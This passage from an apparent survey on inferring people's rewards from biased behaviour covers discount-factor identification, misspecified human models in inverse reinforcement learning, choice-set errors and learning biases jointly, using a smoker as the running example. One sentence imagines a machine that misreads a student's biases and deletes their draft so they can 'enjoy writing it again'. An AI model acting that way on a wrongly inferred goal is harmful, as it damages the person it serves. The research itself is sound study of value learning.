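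Exclusion restrictions are an alternative, and Abbring and Daljord collect several sources of them. One is an American drug insurance plan in which patients paid 25% of their costs while their yearly spending was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost until it reached $5,726. If buying a drug has the same immediate payoff anywhere below $2,510, patients who cut back shortly before that threshold must be looking ahead. Another is a petrol loyalty scheme whose customers bought more often as they approached a reward. Their points brought the reward closer without changing what a tank of petrol was worth that day.

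How strongly a person responds to a difference in their future does not always determine their discount factor, though many applied researchers had assumed it does. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. A person may respond weakly because they care little about a large difference or because they care a lot about a small one, and the discount factor also affects how large the difference is. In simpler cases, such as deciding when to replace a bus engine, one restriction can be enough to give a unique discount factor.

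Exclusion restrictions are also partly testable, because no discount factor fits some patterns of choice once the restriction is imposed. But a false restriction can pass the test and lead to wrong estimates of the person's rewards, so researchers also have to justify any restriction on other grounds.

### A disputed proof about mammograms

*Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2010) tries to recover both present bias and naivety from women's decisions about breast cancer screening. Its model has the β and δ of quasi-hyperbolic discounting and a third parameter, the β that a person expects to have in future. This expected β is 1 for a completely naive person and equal to the actual β for a sophisticated one.

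The mammography study used whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70 as its exclusion restriction. The assumption is that this helps to predict the woman's own health without changing how unpleasant a mammogram is today. That may be wrong, since a woman who has lost her mother may dread the test more. The study estimated the women's β at about 0.72 and the β they expected to have in future at about 0.99. On these estimates, the women were biased towards the present and almost entirely unaware of it, which could help explain why nearly a quarter did not have mammograms as advised.

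The version published in 2015 included a proof that, with enough exclusion restrictions, "almost all" data sets the model could generate would identify its parameters. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, called this result void. Because there are more equations than unknowns, the data sets the model can generate are a negligible part of all conceivable data sets, like a line in a plane. The proof's "almost all" allows exceptions of that size, so the result could hold even if every data set the model can generate failed to identify the parameters.

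They illustrate the problem with two toy models. The first predicts that two measurements will both equal an unknown a, so a can always be recovered from the data. The second predicts that three measurements will all equal a₁ + a₂, so a₁ and a₂ can never be recovered separately. Under Fang and Wang's definition, both models are identified for almost all data.

The mammography estimates may still be right, but the objection invalidates the proof that the data could identify them uniquely. Abbring and Daljord described identification for partly naive people as an open question, although a study of insecticide-treated bed nets settled it in the same year for a three-period model with particular exclusion restrictions.

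### Separating temptation from impatience

In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Fedor Iskhakov showed that two exclusion restrictions narrow a sophisticated person's β and δ to a finite number of possible pairs, except in some special cases. The restrictions give two equations in β and δ, and each possible pair must solve both.

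In the second period of a three-period problem, the person weighs the present against the third period using only the product βδ. Further restrictions on that period's choices reveal only the same product. In the first period, the person compares the second and third periods using δ alone, but knows that their later self will compare them using βδ. How they respond to this disagreement distinguishes β from δ.

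Over longer periods, several pairs may fit. With an unlimited horizon and J states, the theorem allows up to J² pairs. The paper's application to households buying margarine uses 120 states, so two restrictions could leave 14,400 candidates. But the application has far more than two restrictions, because the price of a rival brand doesn't affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today, though it may matter to a household that expects to become attached to that brand. This gives 3,400 usable pairs of states.

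Identification here assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, both in simulations and in the margarine study, the method could estimate the product βδ precisely but not β and δ separately, because they are largely interchangeable in the equations. This is a problem for anyone who wants to help the smoker, because a smoker with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has the same product as a consistent smoker whose discount factor is 1/2, but only the first wished in the morning not to smoke.

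### Commitments as evidence

The paper attributes the imprecision to restrictions that capture preference reversals only indirectly. It suggests using *commitment devices* instead, which are limits on their own future choices that people with foresight sometimes accept or pay for. As of 2020, according to the paper, no one was known to have used these devices formally to identify models of this kind.

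Another theorem by Skalse and Abate gives a reason to look at choices made well in advance. If one policy is better than another without discounting, a hyperbolic discounter who evaluates both far enough ahead will also prefer it. For the smoker, nine hours ahead is far enough. At that distance, the cigarette has a negative value under the pleasure reward and a positive one under the relief reward, as it does without discounting.

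Commitments still need an exclusion restriction to be informative, because someone may throw a packet away just to tidy their bag. Even a simple preference reversal needs one. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. These choices show present bias only if an apple is worth as much to them next year as it is today. Someone who is hungry now could make the same choices without being inconsistent.

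People who don't commit are harder to interpret, because they may be consistent, naive, or aware of the temptation but unable to find a commitment device worth using. Asking them to predict their own behaviour could help to separate these cases, and Fang and Wang mention research on bed nets that explores this approach. A smoker who says each morning that they won't smoke that evening, and then does, is probably naive.

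### Where the theorems stop

Skalse and Abate's main results apply to *episodic* environments, which always end within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that a reward of 1 at every step forever would be worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Values may therefore not exist in an environment that never ends.

No state can recur in such an environment. A smoker who craves a cigarette every evening must be treated as being in a new state each time, and the reward for smoking may differ from one evening to the next. Assuming that a cigarette is worth the same on Tuesday as on Monday is another exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord show that such assumptions can help identify the discount factor when there is a final period.

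Skalse and Abate do not describe exactly which reward functions fit the same behaviour when the person is resolute. A resolute person's scores depend on how much time has passed, but the reward function can't depend on this, so the backward construction may fail.

They also give each person a single, fixed discount curve, although economists' estimates of discount factors vary considerably between kinds of choice. They don't model biases about risk, such as treating a small chance of lung cancer as zero. They also give their learner the correct curve from the start, which nobody observing a real smoker would have.

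## What a wrong model of a person's biases does

In practice, a learner has to assume a discount curve, a noise level and a degree of foresight for the smoker, and some of those assumptions will be wrong. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that real human behaviour differs detectably from data generated by the standard planners. The learner's model is *misspecified* when the assumed planner differs from the person's actual planner. How much this matters depends on whether a small mistake about the planner causes only a small mistake about the reward.

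### Biases as changes to one equation

A rational planner solves the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value V of a state through the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the reward may now depend on where the action leads. The value of a state is what the best action can be expected to bring immediately, plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. A computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the numbers settle.

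Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe each bias as a change to one part of this equation.

| Part changed | Bias | How the person plans |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Noise | Averages over actions, giving better ones exponentially more weight |
| The probabilities T | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n, then rescales |
| The probabilities T | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value), then rescales |
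| The reward R | Loss aversion | Counts a gain of r as log(1 + r) and a loss of r as −c·log(1 + r) |
| The sum of present and future | Attention to extremes | Cares about the most intense moment instead of the total |
| The discount factor γ | Myopia | Uses a smaller γ, or looks only h steps ahead |

Suppose a smoker has a 10% chance of an illness worth −3 and otherwise stays well, worth 0. An optimist with ω = 1 plans as if the risk were about 0.5%. Someone whose resolutions succeed 80% of the time, and who has an illusion of control with n = 2, plans as if they succeeded 94% of the time. Chan and colleagues also include hyperbolic discounting, but in their version people value the next state just as they will when they reach it, so it mostly leaves out the way a naive smoker makes plans and then breaks them.

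They tested these biases on simulated people, whose biases and rewards they could set themselves.

### What a bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible sizes, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The learner knew the simulated person's bias exactly, watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was the *log loss*, −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner that is certain of the right answer scores 0, and one that spreads its belief evenly over all 64 candidates scores 4.16.

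For every bias except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found at least one strength at which a learner with enough data did better with the biased person than with a perfectly rational one. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. After 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative.

This shows only that a bias can help, since these were the best settings from a range and many others made inference worse. The second-best bias is labelled the illusion of control, but its setting of n = 0.1 is closer to the opposite of that illusion. A person with this setting treats an 80% chance as 53%, as if their actions hardly mattered.

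In a second environment, a five-by-five board of ice with holes and two prizes, a bias can make a person's values easier to infer. From one starting point, a rational person always makes a detour round a hole to reach a distant prize worth 4, whether a nearer prize is worth 1 or 0. A myopic person who plans five steps ahead heads for the nearer prize if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. An observer can therefore tell whether the nearer prize has any value only from the myopic person's route.

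A far-sighted person who cares a lot about their health will refuse cigarettes whether they would enjoy them slightly or not at all, so their refusal doesn't reveal which is true. A myopic person smokes only if they enjoy it, so their smoking reveals their enjoyment but very little about how much they value their health.

Noise can be informative for a similar reason. It can show how strong a preference is, whereas an optimiser acts the same way regardless of the strength. Chan and colleagues prove that, in some families of two-action problems, an optimiser's policy gives no information about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies it completely.

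Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four candidate rewards, so a learner that knew nothing would have a log loss of 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward, and the learner's log loss was 1.383. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.690, because those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would presumably have to happen in a simulator.

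### Mistaking a bias for noise

The same board shows what goes wrong when the learner mistakes a myopic person for a noisy optimiser. In a simplified version, a prize worth 1 is two steps away, a prize worth 4 is six steps away, and γ = 0.99. The learner knows only that each prize is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 25 candidate pairs of values. The person takes the nearer prize because they don't look far enough ahead to consider the other one.

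Under Chan and colleagues' noisy model, with β = 10, someone with the true reward would choose the nearer prize less than once in a trillion times. The learner therefore infers from that choice that the nearer prize is worth at least about as much as the distant one. This first observation raises the learner's log loss from 3.2 to about 30.

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that treated people's biases as random noise could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. This harm was much larger than the difference the type of bias made when it was modelled correctly. The harm is partly due to log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, but a machine that acted on the inferred reward would also pursue the wrong goal.

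The learner often did much better than with the noisy model when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. Even confusing the two forms of myopia, a short planning horizon and a small discount factor γ, was better than ignoring myopia. So when inferring the values of a smoker who heavily discounts the future, a rough discount curve may be much better than none.

### Fitting a level of rationality

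A less ambitious remedy is to keep the noisy model but measure how noisy the person is. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give people a known reward to pursue, such as points for crossing squares of certain colours, and find the β that best predicts their choices. The learner then uses this β to infer rewards it doesn't know.

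The simplified board shows why this helps. These are the learner's log losses after it sees the myopic person take the nearer prize:

| Assumed β | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 30 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

At β = 0 the learner treats every choice as random and learns nothing. At higher values it gives the misleading choice more weight. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the model's probability for that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any assumed β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend leaning towards a β that is too low rather than too high.

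In simulations of biased people, a fitted β led to better decisions than the default of 1 when the people were myopic or focused on extremes, but not when they were optimistic. A learner with the correct model of the bias often did far better still. The best β for an optimist varied with the reward, so a value measured on known rewards did not transfer well to unknown ones.

With extreme myopia (γ = 0.1), the noisy model fitted the behaviour closely and the fitted β hardly varied, but the learner still inferred the reward poorly because nearly all rewards fitted equally well.

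Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved inference from the steering and did not worsen inference from the comparisons, where people made few mistakes. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of question to ask. The sample is tiny, but the experimenters could check what the learner inferred because they had told the participants which reward to pursue. Kim and colleagues could not do this in their study of pedestrians and drivers.

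The method would be harder to use with the smoker. An experimenter can ask someone to collect points, but can't give them a known desire for cigarettes and watch how well they pursue it. Skill at a points game may also have little to do with how someone behaves during a craving.

### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one theorem against the idea that a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct inferred reward, and one in favour of it. They describe the reward by a list of numbers θ and measure its error by the squared distance between the true and inferred values of θ. They measure the planner's error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the assumed and actual probabilities of actions match and grows as they move apart.

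The negative theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observations and any tolerance, there is a possible person whose planner stays within that tolerance of the learner's model in every state, but whose reward the learner gets wrong by more than half the largest possible squared error. (The abstract calls the error arbitrarily large, but it can't exceed the range of rewards under consideration.)

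In Hong and colleagues' illustration, actions range from 0 to 1, as does θ, which represents a person's values. A high θ favours high actions. The person in the example has a θ near 0, but people with such a θ overvalue a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. A learner that doesn't model this bias sees the person take action 1 and infers that θ is near 1. If the interval is narrow enough, the person almost never acts within it, so the learner's model of how they choose is nearly correct. Similarly, someone who hates smoking might have an irresistible craving for one second a day, and the learner might happen to observe them during that second. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions.

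In the positive theorem,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities of actions curve as θ changes. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a squared error of 0.04, which is an error of 0.2. Since the bound applies to the square, guaranteeing half the error requires a quarter of the divergence.

The theorem requires c to be greater than zero, a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues think this is natural for many people, but they give a simple counterexample. On a three-by-three grid where θ runs from 0 to 10, moving up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6.

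They also show that the divergence a wrong discount factor can cause is at most proportional to the error in the factor, but the multiplier is large for patient people. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 3.6, which is too loose to guarantee much.

Their experiments are more encouraging than that bound. In grids where simulated people were myopic or underestimated the chance of slipping, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was, and its error fell steadily as the researchers blended more of the players' actual behaviour into its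 model.

This evidence comes from real people, and there is a true answer to compare it against. But the learner's model improved by moving directly towards a copy of the players' behaviour, and nobody would have such a copy for the smoker's whole life. A better psychological theory might correct one bias but leave another that the first had been offsetting.

### When the smallest error is too large

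Skalse and Abate (2023) use a stricter test in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They ask which mistakes about the planner still guarantee that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, as a stronger requirement, ranks all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best policies if, in each state, the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. Skalse's 2025 summary of the paper gives the example of someone who usually does what is best but occasionally picks an action at random. The reluctant smoker doesn't meet this condition, because they take the worse action most often.

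β is the only thing the Boltzmann learner can get wrong and still rank all policies correctly, because an error in β changes the scale of the inferred reward but not its proportions. Ghosal and colleagues' warning about a β that is too high is consistent with this, because their learner has only a few choices to learn from and a fixed list of candidate rewards, while Skalse and Abate's sees the whole policy and can rescale the reward freely.

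A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no such tolerance for mistakes, and none of the standard models tolerates any error in the discount factor. Suppose two smokers have a discount factor of γ = 0.89 per hour, but the learner assumes 0.90. For the first, a cigarette is worth 1 and has no after-effects. For the second, it brings 891 units of pleasure and, an hour later, 1,000 units of harm. Both value it at 1, since 891 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 1, but with γ = 0.90 the second smoker's cigarette would be worth −9. Because the two behave identically, the learner must draw the same conclusion about both, and it will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

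*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate had supposed in their 2023 paper that the rankings would be similar. The 2024 paper uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

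The same holds for errors about the environment. Suppose someone walking on ice aims right and is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One possible reward gives 3 for going straight right and 0 for each diagonal. Another gives −3 for going straight right and 3 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so aiming right on ice is equally worthwhile under either reward. A learner that assumes the ground is dry expects the person to go exactly where they aim, so it values aiming right at 3 under the first reward and −3 under the second. Much smaller errors about the ice can have the same effect if the rewards are large enough.

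### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

In the example of the two smokers, the distortion is the error in the discount factor multiplied by the harm that arrives an hour later, or 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Skalse and Abate put no limit on that harm, so no error is small enough to be safe. If the harm can't exceed 10, the distortion is at most 0.1 and shrinks in proportion to the error in the learner's estimate of γ. This is much closer to the gradual growth that Hong and colleagues describe.

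Hong and colleagues' assumptions also exclude pairs like the two smokers. They assume that only one reward fits the observations best, whereas potential shaping produces many that fit equally well. Strong log-concavity excludes such pairs too, because if the reward can change without changing behaviour, the probabilities don't curve in that direction and c is zero. In their experiments, θ was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there was no second reward to cancel the first.

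The two pairs of researchers also measure errors differently. Suppose one person prefers smoking by 0.01 and another prefers abstaining by 0.01. With β = 1, the first smokes 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Their rewards are very close in squared distance but rank the two actions in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that, by their measure, this makes every continuous planner vulnerable to tiny errors in the observed behaviour. Excluding weak preferences doesn't help, because a reward can be large and still consist almost entirely of parts that cancel out.

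Finally, Hong and colleagues' positive result is an average over possible sets of observations, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward. A single counterexample is enough to rule out that guarantee, even if it is implausible as a description of a person.

Prior knowledge about rewards can therefore matter. Skalse's summary says that such restrictions leave the results largely unchanged, but the 2023 paper notes that they may remove the negative results. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because there is nothing to trade off across time. For a learner with sensible limits on the size of rewards, Hong and colleagues' result seems the better guide. The smoker is still a hard case, because pleasure now and serious harm much later magnify an error in the discount factor.

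### Mistakes that accurate predictions conceal

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A learner that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. A smoker who has never heard of nicotine patches may likewise appear to have rejected them.

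Freedman and colleagues found that the harm depends on how the person's real options differ from the assumed ones. If both sets include the best option and one set contains the other, errors in the two directions cancel out on average. The worst results came when each set contained options that the other lacked, and the best option was in the assumed set but not the real one. The learner could then infer the opposite of the true reward.

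Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified models, add that a model can be wrong about what a person knows or is planning. Someone who keeps forgetting their passwords may seem to want to reset them. Even deciding what counts as an action involves assumptions. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, it isn't clear whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values. Labelling it as an ordinary action in software assumes that it does.

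In one simulation, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task, relaxes until the last possible day and then does it. A consistent planner would start on the first day or never, because delay slightly reduces the reward. After six days, a learner that allows only for noise assigns a very high probability to the person not thinking the task is worth the effort. When the person finally does the work, the learner treats the whole sequence as noise and returns roughly to its original estimate. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

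Long-term plans make such mistakes hard to detect. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would push its accuracy below 99%. Choosing between the models by accuracy would then give the wrong reward.

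The details of the person's work might reveal its purpose, since people study differently for an exam than for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they point out that linguists also had good reasons to think sentences have a tree structure. Models that treated sentences as plain sequences of words still predicted text better. Steinhardt and Evans suggest finding the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. For the smoker, predicting the few mornings when they throw the packet away may matter more than predicting the hundreds of evenings when they smoke.

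## Learning the biases and the reward together

A wrong model of a person's biases can badly mislead a learner, so one alternative is to have a neural network learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a learner that allows only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on this inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

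Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that data alone cannot reveal a person's biases, so Shah and colleagues looked for a few extra assumptions that might be enough to infer them. They assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some tasks.

### What each assumption adds

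Suppose smoking is worth x more to a smoker than abstaining, and craving adds b to the score their planner assigns to smoking. If the smoker chooses with Boltzmann noise (β = 1) and smokes 73% of the time, then x + b = 1. This fits both someone who likes cigarettes (x = 1, b = 0) and someone who would rather abstain (x = −1, b = 2).

If the planner is the same everywhere, b is the same for cigarettes, biscuits and late-night television. Watching the person in these other tasks gives the learner more equations, but each task adds its own unknown x, so b stays undetermined. The assumption is also hard to state precisely. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah pointed out that a list of separate instructions for every environment is technically a single planner. In practice, he and his colleagues used one neural network for all the tasks, which amounts to preferring simple planners.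 Like other simplicity rules, this preference can't distinguish a planner and reward from the same pair with both signs reversed.

The learner can get the missing equation from a task where it already knows the reward. If it knows that another episode of television is worth 1 less to this person than going to bed, and they watch it 73% of the time, then b = 2. If b is also 2 for cigarettes, the person would rather not smoke. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A learner could test whether b is the same in two tasks by fitting the planner on one and predicting behaviour in the other, but only if it knew the rewards in both.

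A learner that assumes the person is nearly optimal starts from b = 0. Together with x = 1, this value fits the smoking perfectly, so the learner keeps it and infers that the person wants to smoke. It would revise its planner only if it observed behaviour that no permitted reward could explain in a rational person, such as paying for a gym membership and then going home.

### Two algorithms

Both of Shah and colleagues' algorithms use a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. Given an environment E and a reward R, the network predicts a policy f(E, R; θ), where θ are its adjustable parameters. A computer can calculate how a small change in θ or R would alter the predicted actions, and so adjust either one until the predictions fit the behaviour.

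The first algorithm requires some tasks with known rewards:

1. On those tasks, adjust θ until the predictions match what the person did.
2. Fix θ, and adjust R on the remaining tasks until the predictions match there too.

The second algorithm assumes near-optimality instead:

1. Simulate optimal agents with random rewards, and adjust θ until the network imitates them.
2. Fix θ, and fit a first estimate of the person's rewards.
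3. Adjust θ and the rewards together.

In the last step, only the starting point keeps the planner close to optimal. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah for AXRP, objected that the strength of the assumption then depends on incidental choices such as how long training runs. Shah agreed that penalising the network for moving away from an optimal planner might be better.

### Better predictions, worse rewards

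Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Six kinds acted without noise: an optimal agent, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent, one that overestimated the chance that its moves would work as intended, and one that underestimated it. The other six were Boltzmann-noisy versions of these.

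Each learner received 8,000 demonstrations. The first algorithm was given the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rest. The researchers scored an inferred reward by computing the best policy for it and measuring how much true reward that policy collected, as a percentage of the maximum. After rearranging the walls, they also checked how often each learner correctly predicted the demonstrator's moves. The table shows averages over the twelve demonstrators, with ten runs for each.

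| How the learner obtained its planner | True reward obtained | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60% |
| Started from a rational planner, then learned jointly | 86.4% | 61% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59% |
| Assumed optimality | 67.0% | 59% |
| Learned jointly without a rational start | 2.6% | 69% |

The learner that didn't start by assuming rationality predicted behaviour best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless, scoring about zero. Shah told AXRP that a random reward would score about the same, because the positive and negative rewards in these grids roughly balance.

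This experimental result illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. Training optimises the network only to match behaviour, and many combinations of planner and reward do that equally well. Unless the planner starts out rational, the learned reward doesn't have to represent what the demonstrator wants, as long as the planner can use it to produce the right moves.

The score is 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards depended very little on whose behaviour the learner had seen. The learner doesn't seem to have been choosing at random between the true reward and its negative, because some runs would then have scored near 90% and others far below zero, whereas the reported spread for each demonstrator is only a few points.

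Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a person is near-optimal. Anyone who chose between the two joint learners by their predictions would pick the one that scored 2.6%. Measuring how close a person is to optimal requires knowing what they want, which is what the learner was supposed to infer.

### When known rewards helped

Shah expected known rewards to help much more than assuming near-optimality, and was surprised that the difference was only about three percentage points. The whole advantage comes from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. For them, the algorithm with known rewards got 98.5% and 98.8%, while the one with a rational start got 75.8% and 77.0%, about the same as assuming Boltzmann rationality. Averaged over the other ten demonstrators, the rational start did slightly better, at 88.4% against 87.7%.

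These two demonstrators are the most like our smoker, who gives in to temptation on many evenings but not all. The results don't show why the rational start failed to correct for their bias. It may be because much of their behaviour already fitted a rational planner with the wrong reward, as in the smoker's equation.

### The cost of an approximate planner

Value iteration networks only approximate planning. Shah and colleagues' network applied the Bellman equation ten times, so it looked about ten moves ahead in a grid whose opposite corners are at least 26 moves apart. When the demonstrator was optimal and the learner correctly assumed so, an exact planner obtained 98.1% of the reward and the network 87.3%. The approximation therefore reduced the reward by about 11 percentage points, which is more than the 7 to 10 points gained by learning the planner instead of assuming Boltzmann rationality.

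Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning. That seems right for the six demonstrators without noise. An exact planner that assumed optimality beat both algorithms on all six, even though five of them were not optimal. With noisy demonstrators it could fail badly, and it scored only 8.7% with the ordinary Boltzmann-rational one. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, well below both algorithms. The fairest comparison would have been with an exact Boltzmann planner, but none was included. Shah told AXRP that such a planner would do better than the network trained to imitate one.

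A better network would reduce the loss from approximation, but it wouldn't help the learner that started without a rational planner and already made the best predictions.

### Where known rewards come from

Games and experiments are the obvious source of known rewards. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of tennis servers that assumes the server wants to win. Behaviour can't confirm this assumption. If a player had taken a bribe and was skilfully losing on purpose, someone using the same method could conclude that the player was trying to win but had strange ideas about where to serve.

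Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. A second £100 may be worth less to someone than the first, but two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so they should be worth twice as much as one. This assumes that people value a chance in proportion to its probability. If people care only about money, the usual choices in the Allais paradox contradict that assumption. The experimenter would therefore be assuming part of the planner to know the reward.

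Banerjee and colleagues, who infer what drivers pay attention to, assume that the learner knows the entire reward. In their model, a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. The probability of planning with a set of objects C is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ·nᵢ(C)),

where V(C) is how well a plan based on those objects would really turn out, |C| is the number of objects the driver has to keep in mind, and nᵢ(C) is how many are of type i. The bias λᵢ makes the driver more or less likely to notice that type. The learner looks for the biases that make the observed driving most probable.

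In one simple road scene, reaching the goal is worth 100, hitting a traffic cone is worth −10, and hitting a parked car is worth −100. A car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice (λ = −10) crosses the first patch of ice but avoids the second. A driver with a strong bias (λ = −100) crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 such drivers and recovered their biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for overlooking a parked car is so large that V(C) largely determines whether the driver notices it, so the bias has little effect on behaviour. In ten traffic scenes taken from real recordings, 80 short drives (about 12 minutes of driving) were enough to recover three other biases of a simulated driver.

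They also fitted a standard model with unlimited attention to a driver who tended to overlook ice. The model was given the true rewards, and the fitting could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount rate. It still reproduced the driving badly. The real driver used two icy gaps between cones about equally often, while the fitted model mostly avoided the second gap and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

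Behaviour can therefore be evidence against a planner when the possible rewards are limited. If the reward could have taken any value for every action in every square, the standard model could have matched how often the driver made each move. Banerjee and colleagues leave joint inference of rewards and attention to later work, and haven't yet tested the method on human drivers.

### Watching someone who is still learning

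Some mistakes come from inexperience and disappear with practice. Researchers often study them with a *multi-armed bandit*, in which a person repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Someone who knows the best machine plays only that one, so their choices don't show how much worse the others are. A beginner tries the others too, and the sooner they give up on a machine, the worse it probably is.

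Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, proved that an observer's estimates of the payouts can become as accurate as desired if the beginner uses a known type of strategy that favours machines whose payouts might still turn out to be high. They also proved that, whatever strategy the beginner uses, exploring less limits how precisely an observer can estimate the payouts.

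An observer who knows only that the person is a no-regret learner can generally infer no more than which action is best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves this with someone who always plays the first machine. Their regret is zero whether that machine pays 1 and the others nothing or all the machines pay the same, so the observer can't tell the two cases apart, however long they watch. But predicting the best action is easy, because an observer who always recommends the person's previous choice loses at most one turn's reward more than the person does.

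Observers can learn more from someone who chooses with Boltzmann noise and whose estimates of the payouts converge to the true values. The paper's method converts how often the person chooses each action into a reward, as the log-odds calculation did for the smoker. If the person's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of turns, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. This guarantee applies only after the person has tried every action, and it is weak for actions they rarely choose.

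*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) extends this approach to a broad family of randomised strategies. If the observer can estimate how likely the person is to choose each machine, it can calculate how much better the person *believes* one machine to be than another. The error in this calculation depends on how well the observer estimates those probabilities and on how far the person's strategy differs from the assumed one. The paper argues that, without further information, the actions of someone who is still learning can reveal nothing about rewards beyond these beliefs.

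The no-regret assumption is only partly testable. If one action is clearly best, a no-regret learner has to settle on it eventually, so someone who keeps switching between two habits for decades probably isn't a no-regret learner. But settling on an action doesn't show that it is best for the person. A smoker who tries to quit several times in their thirties and then smokes every day for the rest of their life looks like a learner who has finished learning, and the observer would conclude that they wanted to smoke.

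### A biased user and an unbiased twin

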